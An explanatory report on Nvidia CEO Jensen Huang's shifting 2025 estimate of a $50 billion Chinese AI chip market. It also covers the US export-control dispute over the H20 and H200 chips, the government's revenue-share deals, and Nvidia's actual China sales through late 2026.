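# Jensen Huang's 2025 estimate of a $50 billion China AI chip market

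## What did Huang say, and what does the $50 billion measure?

In 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said several times that China's market for AI chips was worth about $50 billion a year, or soon would be, while arguing that US export controls should let his company sell there. Huang used the same figure from May to August 2025, but the year it referred to changed, as did whether it covered the whole Chinese market or only Nvidia's part of it.

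### Background

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Huang told the US Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he co-founded the company 33 years ago. He resigned in November 2026, but the board brought him back on 23 November, as Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, and he still leads the company.

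The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20, a cut-down member of its Hopper generation made for Chinese customers. On 9 April 2025 the government began to require an export licence for the H20 as well, and shipments stopped. An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or customer. When Huang first quoted $50 billion four weeks later, Nvidia had no competitive data-centre accelerator that it could ship to China without a licence. Its newer Blackwell generation was already off limits.

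Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers roughly February 2025 to January 2026. The company reported results and held earnings calls for its first and second quarters on 28 May and 27 August 2025. First-quarter revenue was $44 billion, so $50 billion a year from China would have been a little more than the whole company's revenue for that quarter.

### The statements, in order

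Huang first gave the estimate on 6 May 2025, in a CNBC interview at a software conference in Las Vegas. He said that "in the next couple or three years" China was "probably going to be a $50 billion market", and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss". He did not say what kind of market he meant, and reporters described it differently. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns of 'tremendous loss'* (Capoot, 2025), CNBC's write-up, referred to China's artificial intelligence market. *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* (Lim, 2025) referred to an AI chip market, but its headline described a $50 billion "AI market".

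Two weeks later Huang was in Taipei for Computex, a computer trade show, and now spoke of the market in the present tense instead of the future. "The China market is about $50 billion a year", he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), which took place on 19 May, and he compared the sum to the whole of Boeing. Just before that he had said that Nvidia "walked away from $15 billion of sales" because of the H20 restriction. He therefore counted lost sales separately from the $50 billion, which was his estimate of the market's annual size.

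At a press session during the same show, Huang moved the date again. He guessed that "next year, the whole dang market" would probably be worth $50 billion, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He was referring to 2026, and plainly to all suppliers' combined sales. A few sentences later, however, he spoke of "the $50 billion market opportunity to Nvidia". The transcript is undated, but in it Huang also said that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, a remark that TrendForce's *Jensen Huang* (2025) dates to 21 May.

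Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, worded the estimate most carefully. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 May, she warned that Nvidia would be harmed if it were shut out of China's market for AI accelerators, which the company expected to "grow to nearly $50 billion". When an analyst then asked how much China revenue was still at risk, she replied that Nvidia put the "TAM" at "close to about $50 billion in the future". TAM stands for total addressable market, meaning the sales a company could compete for if nothing barred it, rather than its actual sales. Unlike Huang on CNBC, Kress named the product, but she gave no year. Huang, who spoke after her opening remarks, described the market as though it were already that size: "The $50 billion China market is effectively closed to US industry".

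On the next results call, Huang applied the figure to Nvidia's own opportunity in the current year. Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 27 August, how far the company could grow in China. Huang answered that he had estimated the market "to be about $50 billion of opportunity for us this year". He added that if Nvidia "were able to address it with competitive products", and if the market was $50 billion that year, "you would expect it to grow, say, 50% per year", in line with AI markets elsewhere.

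The meaning of that answer depends on its punctuation. The published transcript has a full stop after "this year", which applies the condition about competitive products to the growth rate and leaves the $50 billion unconditional. It seems more likely that Huang meant the $50 billion as Nvidia's opportunity if it could sell competitive products. He expected growth because AI markets were growing everywhere, which does not depend on what Nvidia may ship to China. The rest of the call fits this reading too. Kress said that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the following quarter if the political obstacles cleared. Even $5 billion a quarter comes to only $20 billion a year, so a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia would require a better chip than the H20. Huang used the same answer to argue for selling Blackwell in China.

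The coverage left out most of this. Fortune (2025) reported a "$50 billion opportunity" in the world's second-largest computing market, a phrase that fits any of the earlier versions equally well.

Huang's later remarks on China have tended to be vaguer. In May 2026, according to a Reuters report in The News, he called the Chinese market "very large, of course" but gave no dollar figure. The $200 billion in that report's headline is a forecast for central processors, the general-purpose chips in computers. It includes China but is unrelated to the $50 billion. In an October 2026 interview, published the following month in *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026), he described the opportunity in China as "large and growing", again without a figure.

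### How far apart the versions are

If "market" meant everything China spends on building AI data centres, the $50 billion would contain only $29 billion to $35 billion of the kinds of products Nvidia sells, which include networking equipment as well as accelerators. This estimate uses figures Huang gave on the August call, where he said that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion. Kress's wording suggests that the $50 billion covers chips alone, and it is probably the best guide to what Nvidia meant because she was speaking for the company on a results call. The May forecast on CNBC could be read either way.

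The gap between the whole market and Nvidia's part is at least as large. If all suppliers together sell $50 billion and Nvidia holds the 50% share that Huang claimed at Computex, Nvidia's part is $25 billion. If Nvidia alone could sell $50 billion at that share, the whole market is $100 billion. At Nvidia's old share of 95%, the two readings put the whole market at $50 billion and about $53 billion. Huang may have used them interchangeably because for years they had differed so little. A middle reading is that "opportunity for us" means the addressable market, regardless of how much of it Nvidia would win. That is possible, though "for us" is an odd way to put it.

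The estimate also depends on the year. At Huang's growth rate of 50% a year, $50 billion in 2025 becomes $75 billion in 2026 and $112.5 billion in 2027. He offered the rate loosely ("say"), but it was roughly consistent with his other numbers. He said on the same call that capital spending by the four largest cloud companies had doubled in two years, or about 41% a year.

At the same 50% growth rate, a market that reaches $50 billion in 2027 would have been about $22 billion in 2025, and one that reaches it in 2028 would have been about $15 billion. The August estimate is therefore between two and three and a half times as large as the 2025 market implied by the May forecast, although both figures are $50 billion. The table applies the 50% rate to each dated version of the estimate. Huang stated that rate only in August, so the results for the earlier statements are illustrations, not figures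 he gave.

| Statement (2025) | What the $50 billion covers | Year it applies to | Implied size in 2025 | Implied size in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 6 May | A "market", not specified | 2027 or 2028 | $15–22 billion | $33–50 billion |
| Huang, 19 May | The China market, per year | 2025 | $50 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Huang, about 21 May | The whole market, then Nvidia's opportunity | 2026 | $33 billion | $75 billion |
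| Kress, 28 May | AI accelerators, addressable market | None given | Cannot be derived | Cannot be derived |
| Huang, 28 May | The market closed to US industry | 2025, by implication | $50 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Huang, 27 August | Opportunity for Nvidia | 2025 | $50 billion | $112.5 billion |

Nvidia may have learned something over the summer that justified the jump, but Huang gave no such reason. The company does not appear to have published a method for any version of the estimate. Huang said "my guess is" and "I've estimated", while Kress said "we believe" and "we assess". Neither cited a data source or a list of customers.

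Nvidia's other disclosures lead to a similar figure, though nothing shows that Huang calculated it this way. Kress said on the May call that H20 revenue would have been about $7 billion in the first fiscal quarter without the new rule, and that the company had planned for $8 billion of orders in the second. That is $15 billion in half a year, or $30 billion a year. If this was half of the market, the whole market was running at about $60 billion a year. Both inputs are uncertain, because Chinese customers who expected tighter rules had reason to order early, which would inflate the $15 billion, and Huang did not say whether his 50% was a share of revenue or of chips. Still, the calculation suggests that $50 billion was plausible for all suppliers in 2025. It gives less support to $50 billion for Nvidia alone, which would require customers to spend far more on better chips than they were spending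 on the H20.

### What would confirm or refute each version

Since these are different claims, they need different evidence.

- **The May forecast** is about total sales in China in 2027 or 2028, whoever makes the chips. Figures for those years will settle it, and until then the most anyone can do is ask whether the market is on course. It could fail in either direction: a market well past $50 billion by 2026 would mean that Huang had been too cautious. Huang attached no condition about Nvidia's access, so sales by Chinese chipmakers count in full.
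- **The Computex guess** is the same claim with an earlier deadline, and total sales for 2026 test it. The present-tense remarks of 19 and 28 May need the market to have been near $50 billion already in 2025.
- **Kress's version** is the hardest to refute because it has no deadline. It comes true in whatever year China's accelerator market reaches nearly $50 billion. Only a market that levelled off well short of that would count against it.
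- **The August estimate** is about what Nvidia could have sold under rules that did not exist. Low Nvidia revenue from China cannot refute it, since the US government licensed nothing stronger than the H20 until December 2025, when it agreed to allow the H200, a better Hopper chip, for some customers.

The August estimate can still be checked indirectly. One check is whether Chinese buyers had the money. By Huang's own ratio, Nvidia receives $35 billion of every $50 billion to $60 billion spent on AI data centres, so Nvidia sales of $50 billion imply total spending of roughly $71 billion to $86 billion in a single year. If the combined capital budgets of China's cloud and internet companies in 2025 fell far short of that, the estimate was too high as a statement about Nvidia's own sales. Orders for the H200 would be a second check because they show what customers wanted once a stronger chip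 was on offer, although Beijing's attitude to American chips affects those orders too. On the looser reading, where "opportunity" means only the market Nvidia could compete for, the estimate requires only $50 billion of Chinese demand for accelerators in 2025, counting what buyers bought from any supplier and what they would have bought if they could.

The growth claim can be tested separately, against a market of $75 billion in 2026 and $112.5 billion in 2027. Whether slower growth would count against Huang again depends on how one reads the awkward full stop in the transcript. It would if he was simply forecasting Chinese demand, but not if the growth depended on Nvidia having access with competitive products.

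## How was the figure used in the dispute over H20 exports?

Huang used the $50 billion figure to show what the halt in H20 shipments would cost the United States. By the end of 2025, the U.S. government had reversed its position on the H20 and agreed to license a much stronger chip. Huang's opponents mostly did not dispute that the Chinese market was large, but they saw its size as a reason not to sell.

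### The decisions, April 2025 to January 2026

The licence requirement of 9 April 2025 covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory and with other chips). Nvidia disclosed this six days later in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the filing, officials worried that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one.

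Huang spent the next three months arguing against the restriction, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the change on CNBC the next day, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to come to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. His argument about dependence was close to Huang's own, but neither that argument nor the link to trade talks depends on the market being worth $50 billion.

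On 11 August President Donald Trump told reporters that he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its H20 revenue from China in return for allowing the exports, and that Huang had negotiated it down to 15%. AMD faced the same terms for its MI308 chip. On Nvidia's results call on 27 August, Kress said that officials expected to receive the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. By then Huang wanted to sell Blackwell chips in China as well as resume H20 sales.

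On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) places the decision a few weeks after Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in Busan, so diplomacy may again have counted for more than market size.

The Commerce Department implemented the decision with a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for chips of this class by default. Under the rule, they review each application individually if the chip stays below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The H200 is below these limits, but Blackwell's data-centre chips are not. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The rule also caps a chip's shipments to China at half the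 volume that US customers buy. At equal prices, Nvidia could therefore sell $50 billion of H200s to China only if it sold about $100 billion of them in the United States.

The government collects its 25% through a tariff, which Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the charge falls on an import. The government probably uses this indirect method because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

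### Huang's case for selling

Huang made the argument in many places and never set it out formally, but it has four steps.

1. China is a very large market for AI chips, worth about $50 billion a year.
2. Giving up that market costs the United States revenue, taxes and jobs.
3. China will build advanced AI whether or not it can buy American chips. Huang told the state broadcaster CCTV in July 2025 that Chinese AI would keep advancing without Nvidia, according to a transcript from Geopolitechs (2025).
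4. Shutting Nvidia out gives Chinese chipmakers a home market without their strongest competitor. They can use the income to improve their products and sell them abroad, while developers learn to write software for Chinese chips instead of American ones. Huang was still making this point about Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, in December 2026, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported.

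Only the economic argument depends much on the $50 billion estimate. If the true figure is half as large, so is the lost revenue. The argument also requires the $50 billion to be Nvidia's own potential sales rather than the size of the whole market.

Huang's tax figure looks too high even on his own numbers. In the Stratechery interview, he estimated the tax lost on $15 billion of H20 sales at about $3 billion. The US corporate tax rate is 21% of profit, so Nvidia would owe that much only if about $14 billion of the $15 billion were profit. Employees' income tax could make up some of the difference, but Huang did not say he had included it.

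Most of Huang's strategic argument would hold even if his market estimate were wrong by a factor of two. The claim that China will build AI anyway does not depend on the estimate. The argument about sheltered rivals depends on it to some extent, because Huawei needs enough customers to pay for developing new chips, but a $20 billion market might be enough. The contest over software depends more on how many developers use a chip than on what their employers paid for it.

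### What $50 billion means in chips

Opponents started from the premise that computing power is what Chinese AI developers lack most. They could cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. If that is right, every chip sold eases the main constraint on Chinese AI, and a larger market means that Chinese developers gain more capability.

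John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, made this objection to the H20 in a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, arguing that the chip outperformed what Chinese companies could make themselves. Later that month, a group of former officials and policy researchers also wrote to Lutnick. The group, which included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, rejected the idea that the H20 was outdated, noting that it is good at inference (running a finished model rather than training one). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also opposed selling China powerful chips, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting the sales, just as Huang has one in making them.

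Opponents of H20 exports could also use Huang's figure by converting it into a number of chips. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Nvidia was quoting Chinese distributors $12,000 to $15,000 per H20. At those prices, $50 billion would buy 3.3 million to 4.2 million H20s a year. Huang saw those sales as a year of lost American revenue and Moolenaar saw them as several million accelerators in Chinese data centres, so neither had any reason to argue for a smaller number.

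The amount of computing power also depends on which chip China can buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2025 that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. By that ratio, $50 billion of H20s equals roughly 560,000 to 690,000 H200s. The US government had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies by November 2026, so on paper it had approved about as much processing power as $50 billion of H20s would have supplied. (The comparison suits training better than inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The H20 is only slightly behind the H200 there.)

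The H200 provides more processing power per dollar than the H20. The two would be equal only if an H200 cost $72,000 to $90,000, and it sells for far less. The August estimate was probably based on a better chip than the H20. If so, the $50 billion of sales Huang wanted would have given China considerably more computing power than the amount calculated using the H20.

These are gross figures, but the security argument depends on how much computing power China gains compared with what it would have had otherwise. If Chinese chipmakers would have supplied half of that capacity anyway, 3.3 million to 4.2 million H20s would add the equivalent of only 1.7 million to 2.1 million.

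The quality of Chinese chips creates a difficulty for both sides. If they are good substitutes for Nvidia's, as Huang implied when he said that China would manage without him, the controls achieve little, but Nvidia would have to compete with Huawei for the $50 billion and could not expect to win all of it. If they are poor substitutes, Nvidia could win most of the market, but withholding its chips does slow China down. Huang's opponents have a problem too, because the better Huawei's chips become, the less the controls achieve for the revenue they cost. How many chips Chinese companies could make therefore matters more to the dispute than whether the market is worth $50 billion or $30 billion.

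### Huang's replies, and the answers to them

Huang disputed the idea that chips alone decide the AI race. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), a public conversation held five days before the H200 decision, he described AI as a stack of layers that starts with energy, where he said China had about twice the American supply. This is a fair point about the race overall, but it does not help the case for selling chips to China, because extra chips are worth more there if the country has plenty of electricity and too few chips to use it.

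His argument about sheltered rivals has a different weakness, which became clear only after he won the H200 licences. Beijing at first blocked H200 imports and then let in small quantities, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). American permission to sell therefore does not necessarily expose Huawei to competition, because the Chinese government can still protect it. Huang could answer that US restrictions helped push Beijing in that direction. That may be a reason to regret the earlier controls, but it would not show that lifting them reopens the market.

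Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He was less definite under oath on 1 December 2026, when he told two House committees that he did not know of any use of Nvidia chips by the Chinese military and that he deferred to the government on such questions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority concluded that he was not qualified to make national security judgements. His answers give little support to his earlier assurance, although the summary is partisan and a chief executive need not be an expert on the Chinese army.

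The committee also objected to the buyers. The companies with H200 licences included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Both deny military ties.

The opposition came from both parties. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, demanding an end to any flow of advanced chips to China, though he was speaking mainly about smuggling and remote access. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attacked the permitted sales as well, saying Huang had spent years raising Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk".

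### How Trump and Huang bargained over the revenue share

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, returned 11 days later, and described the negotiation at the House interview on 1 December. "President Trump started at 50 percent", he said. He thought that was too high and suggested 15%, then accepted when Trump decided on 25%. Cameron (2026) quotes the transcript in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* and links the whole exchange to the H200. The outcome supports this, since 25% was the rate for the H200 and never for the H20.

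Other accounts make it easy to confuse the two deals. The Information's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales* mentions a 50% share of Nvidia's chip sales in China without naming a chip. BigGo Finance lists the 50% in a table with the H20 and H200 rates but does not say which chip it was for. The deals are also easy to confuse because 15% appears in both negotiations, as the result of one and Huang's counter-offer in the other.

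| Share of revenue | Chip | Where the figure came from | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | H20 | Trump's request, by his own account in August 2025 | Huang bargained it down |
| 15% | H20 | The result announced in August 2025 | The government published no regulation for it |
| 50% | H200 | Trump's opening request, by Huang's account | Huang called it too high |
| 15% | H200 | Huang's counter-offer | Trump chose a higher rate |
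| 25% | H200 | Trump's decision of December 2025 | The January 2026 tariff put it into effect |

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke to House investigators on 2 December 2026 about the 15% payment on H20 sales. According to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), he had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay because he saw no legal basis for the demand. Newspapers commonly wrote that Nvidia had agreed to pay, but Teter's account is consistent with what Kress told investors in August 2025 and with Huang's statement to the committees that Nvidia had never paid the government a share of revenue before the 25% arrangement. The H20 "deal" seems to have been something the government expected but Nvidia never accepted as binding.

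Huang also told the committees that a 50% share would have made it very difficult to earn a profit. It seems that a profit would have been difficult but not impossible. In late 2025 Nvidia kept a little over 70% of its revenue after the cost of its products, and spent about 10% of revenue running the company. Paying out half of revenue would have left it roughly 10%, or less if the China chips earned lower margins than its other products.

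If Nvidia had sold $50 billion a year in China, the U.S. government's share would have been $7.5 billion at 15%, $12.5 billion at 25% and $25 billion at 50%. A large market therefore gave the government a financial reason to approve sales, which troubled critics from the start. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, said in 2025 that the United States should not gamble with national security to raise revenue. His objection is hard to answer on security grounds, because a fee does not make a chip less useful to the buyer. A supporter could say that the fee merely gives taxpayers a share of sales that were safe to allow anyway, but then the sales must be justified without counting the revenue.

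Huang defended the arrangement by citing the size of the Chinese market, as he had in 2025, but he now said that the market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. He called the chance to compete there "a big gift for us." He also said that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists that exchange among its highlights. Huang said Nvidia would pay the same 25% on Blackwell sales if the government asked. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

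## What did Nvidia sell in China, and why so little?

Nvidia reported $7 billion to $8 billion of H20 and H200 sales to China in the seven quarters from February 2025 to October 2026. Its revenue from China in fiscal 2025 alone was $17.1 billion, about 13% of its total revenue, according to its annual report, although that figure includes gaming cards and other products. US rules explain most of the shortfall up to July 2025. After that, Nvidia had licences but sold little under them, mainly because Beijing discouraged or blocked the purchases.

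### Sales, charges and guidance

| Period | Sales to China | What else Nvidia disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, full year | $17.1 billion, all products | About 13% of company revenue |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | $2.5 billion of H20s unshipped; $4.5 billion charge; about $8 billion of sales lost in the next quarter |
| Quarter to July 2025 | No H20s | $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s possible in the next quarter |
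| Quarter to October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | No China data-centre computing revenue in guidance |
| Early 2026 | No H200 revenue at first | |
| Quarter to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion of H200s | None in guidance |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips | None in guidance; shipments stopped |

Nvidia (2025) reported in its results release that all of the $4.6 billion in H20 sales in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 came before the licence requirement of 9 April. The $4.5 billion charge covered H20 stock and commitments to suppliers. Kress explained on Nvidia's May 2025 call that the charge was lower than the $5.5 billion first estimated because the company could reuse some of the materials. Without the charge, Nvidia's gross margin would have been 71.3% instead of 61%.

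Kress also said in May that the H20 had no market outside China, which turned out to be slightly wrong. In the July 2025 quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its earlier provision, according to its August call. It had no H20 revenue from China that quarter. China still accounted for a low single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue, which must have come from other products.

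Kress had hoped for $2 billion to $5 billion in H20 sales in the October quarter, but Nvidia sold about $50 million. Large orders "never materialized", she said on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Reported H20 sales to China for fiscal 2026 add up to roughly $4.7 billion, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the year.

Nvidia at first had no revenue from the H200 in China in 2026, even though the US had decided to license the chip, and it wrote down $400 million of inventory. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that H200 shipments to China-based customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million.

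Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the October 2026 quarter, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This was its best quarter for such chips since the H20 restriction, but only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia announced for the period. Four quarters at that level would bring in $9.6 billion.

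There may not be four. Kress, then interim chief executive, gave the $2.4 billion figure on 17 November, when Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in the next quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

When Nvidia leaves China out of its guidance, it doesn't necessarily expect to sell nothing there. It did so in August 2026, citing geopolitical uncertainty, and then sold $2.4 billion of chips in China. The November guidance, which also left China out, is more informative because shipments had stopped.

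### What the H20 orders show about demand

Demand exceeded sales. H20 demand ran at about $30 billion a year in the first half of fiscal 2026, including chips that Nvidia could not ship.

The orders seem to have been real. Kress said that Nvidia had received further H20 orders for later quarters, and that the charge reflected what it had bought and committed to buy to fill them. If an H20 cost Nvidia 40% to 50% of its selling price, the original $5.5 billion of inventory and commitments would have supported $11 billion to $14 billion of sales. That is consistent with the unfilled orders, which were worth $10.5 billion for the two quarters alone.

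Whether customers would have kept ordering at that pace is less certain, because some may have been buying ahead of tighter rules. The timing of shipments is at least consistent with a rush. Nvidia shipped about $450 million of H20s a week before 9 April, but the $2.5 billion it could not ship was due in the remaining two and a half weeks of the quarter, at about twice that rate. (Suppliers often ship more towards the end of a quarter anyway, so this is weak evidence.)

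Genuine demand was also growing. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s because DeepSeek's models had become popular.

The size of the stockpiling effect depends on how far ahead customers were buying. If they ordered in six months what they would otherwise have ordered in nine, the underlying rate was about $20 billion a year instead of $30 billion. Fiscal 2025 sales suggest a rough floor of $17 billion, although they include other products and so overstate spending on accelerators. H20 demand in 2025 seems to have been between $20 billion and $30 billion. Customers would presumably have spent more on better chips, but the H20 figures don't show how much more.

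Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each. These orders, worth about $54 billion, are the closest thing to direct support for Huang's figure as an estimate of Nvidia's own potential sales. However, they were for 2026, while his August estimate was for 2025. The buyers also placed them before they knew whether Beijing would let the chips in, and after three years of restrictions they had good reason to order more than they needed immediately.

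### Why licences did not become sales

Sales in autumn 2025 are the clearest evidence that the US government was no longer the only obstacle. Nvidia sold almost nothing, even though some Chinese customers had licences for the H20 by late August and Nvidia had stock ready to ship. Kress said Nvidia could build more if further orders and licences arrived.

Chinese authorities had spent the summer discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including possible "backdoors" that would let outsiders control the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that the authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks about selling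 China Nvidia's fourth-best chip had offended Chinese leaders and contributed to the pressure. In September the same newspaper reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

Kress blamed the missing orders on geopolitics and an "increasingly competitive market in China". The two are hard to separate, because Beijing was steering customers towards Chinese chips while those chips were improving. Competition probably mattered less, since Chinese companies were trying to order enormous numbers of H200s a few months later, which would have been unlikely if domestic chips met their needs. Competition may have mattered more for the H20, which was much closer to what Chinese chipmakers could offer.

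The H200 ran into the same problem. In January 2026, just as the US licensing rule was taking effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted to enter the country. Beijing approved a first batch later that month, but the chips arrived slowly, as Nvidia's revenue shows.

The US government had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s by November 2026. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $15.7 billion, less than a third of Huang's $50 billion estimate. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the July and October quarters totalled between $2.4 billion and $3.3 billion, or roughly 90,000 to 120,000 chips at that price. This suggests that Nvidia had shipped about 15% to 20% of the chips it was allowed to.

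Nvidia's own incentives may have contributed slightly to the low sales. Kress said in August 2026 that H200 sales to China lowered the company's overall profit margin. The US government's 25% share is a likely reason. If Nvidia bears the full cost, a chip that would normally earn a 75% margin earns only 50%. Nvidia also had plenty of other customers. It expected supply to limit its growth through fiscal 2028, and on the November call Kress said that some customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to the translation in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Huang was still lobbying to sell Blackwell in China, so Nvidia does not seem to have been reluctant to sell there, but the lower margin and the demand elsewhere made the lost sales easier to bear.

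The United States then tightened its own rules again. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on third-party data centres abroad (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department wants to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips there. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a higher risk that buyers would divert the chips.

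CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule as temporary. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), but companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

This rule cannot explain the previous year's low sales, and it mainly affects chips outside China. Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China one day after the announcement, but the timing does not show that the rule caused the halt. The company was under unusual political pressure that week, following Huang's resignation. On the day of the results call, its board announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

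### Orders and projects that are not revenue

Two Reuters reports from late 2026 contain figures that are much larger than those in Nvidia's recent accounts, or at least easy to confuse with them. In October, Reuters reported more than $35 billion of Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500, one of Nvidia's professional graphics cards. Nvidia could perhaps fill 5% to 10% of them, which would bring in $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion.

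Nvidia records revenue only when it delivers a product, so at least 90% of the $35 billion in orders was unlikely to appear in its accounts soon. The total probably also overstates demand, because a company that wants 100 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for 1,000, or to place the same order with several distributors and cancel the others once one is filled. The report is still evidence that Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia products and had trouble getting them, but it is a poor guide to how much they would have spent if supply had been plentiful.

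By contrast, the November report's total is small and covers much more than chips. Reuters examined over 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) worth of projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026). The buyers included large technology companies, universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments.

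That $3.2 billion includes buildings and power systems, and combines planned investments with signed contracts and finished installations. Thousands of Nvidia chips were due at one site in the north-western province of Gansu before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. If all the projects were completed, they would contain about $2 billion of Nvidia equipment, based on Huang's ratio of Nvidia products to total data-centre cost. Some of that money would go to resellers, and Nvidia may already have counted the original sales in another country or an earlier year.

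The review also covers only projects that left public documents, and companies buying restricted chips have good reason not to advertise them. The $3.2 billion is therefore probably too low as a measure of all such projects in China, even though it is too high as a measure of chip purchases in the ones Reuters found.

### Why Nvidia's accounts do not show where its chips end up

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 figure for China is based on where it sent the bill, which can differ from where the chips went. In the July 2025 quarter, for example, 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $10 billion, was billed to Singapore because many customers handle their invoices there. Nvidia ships almost all of those products elsewhere.

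Some critics have suspected that sales billed to Singapore were really going to China. Kress said that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. If so, other customers accounted for no more than about $100 million that quarter. Her figure addresses the suspicion about invoices but does not rule out diversion to China, because Nvidia also sells through server makers elsewhere and later owners can resell the equipment.

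Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Nvidia records a sale to the data centre's owner or to the company that built the servers, so the sale doesn't appear in its China figures. These rentals could meet a good deal of Chinese demand, and the US rule of November 2026 is supposed to restrict them.

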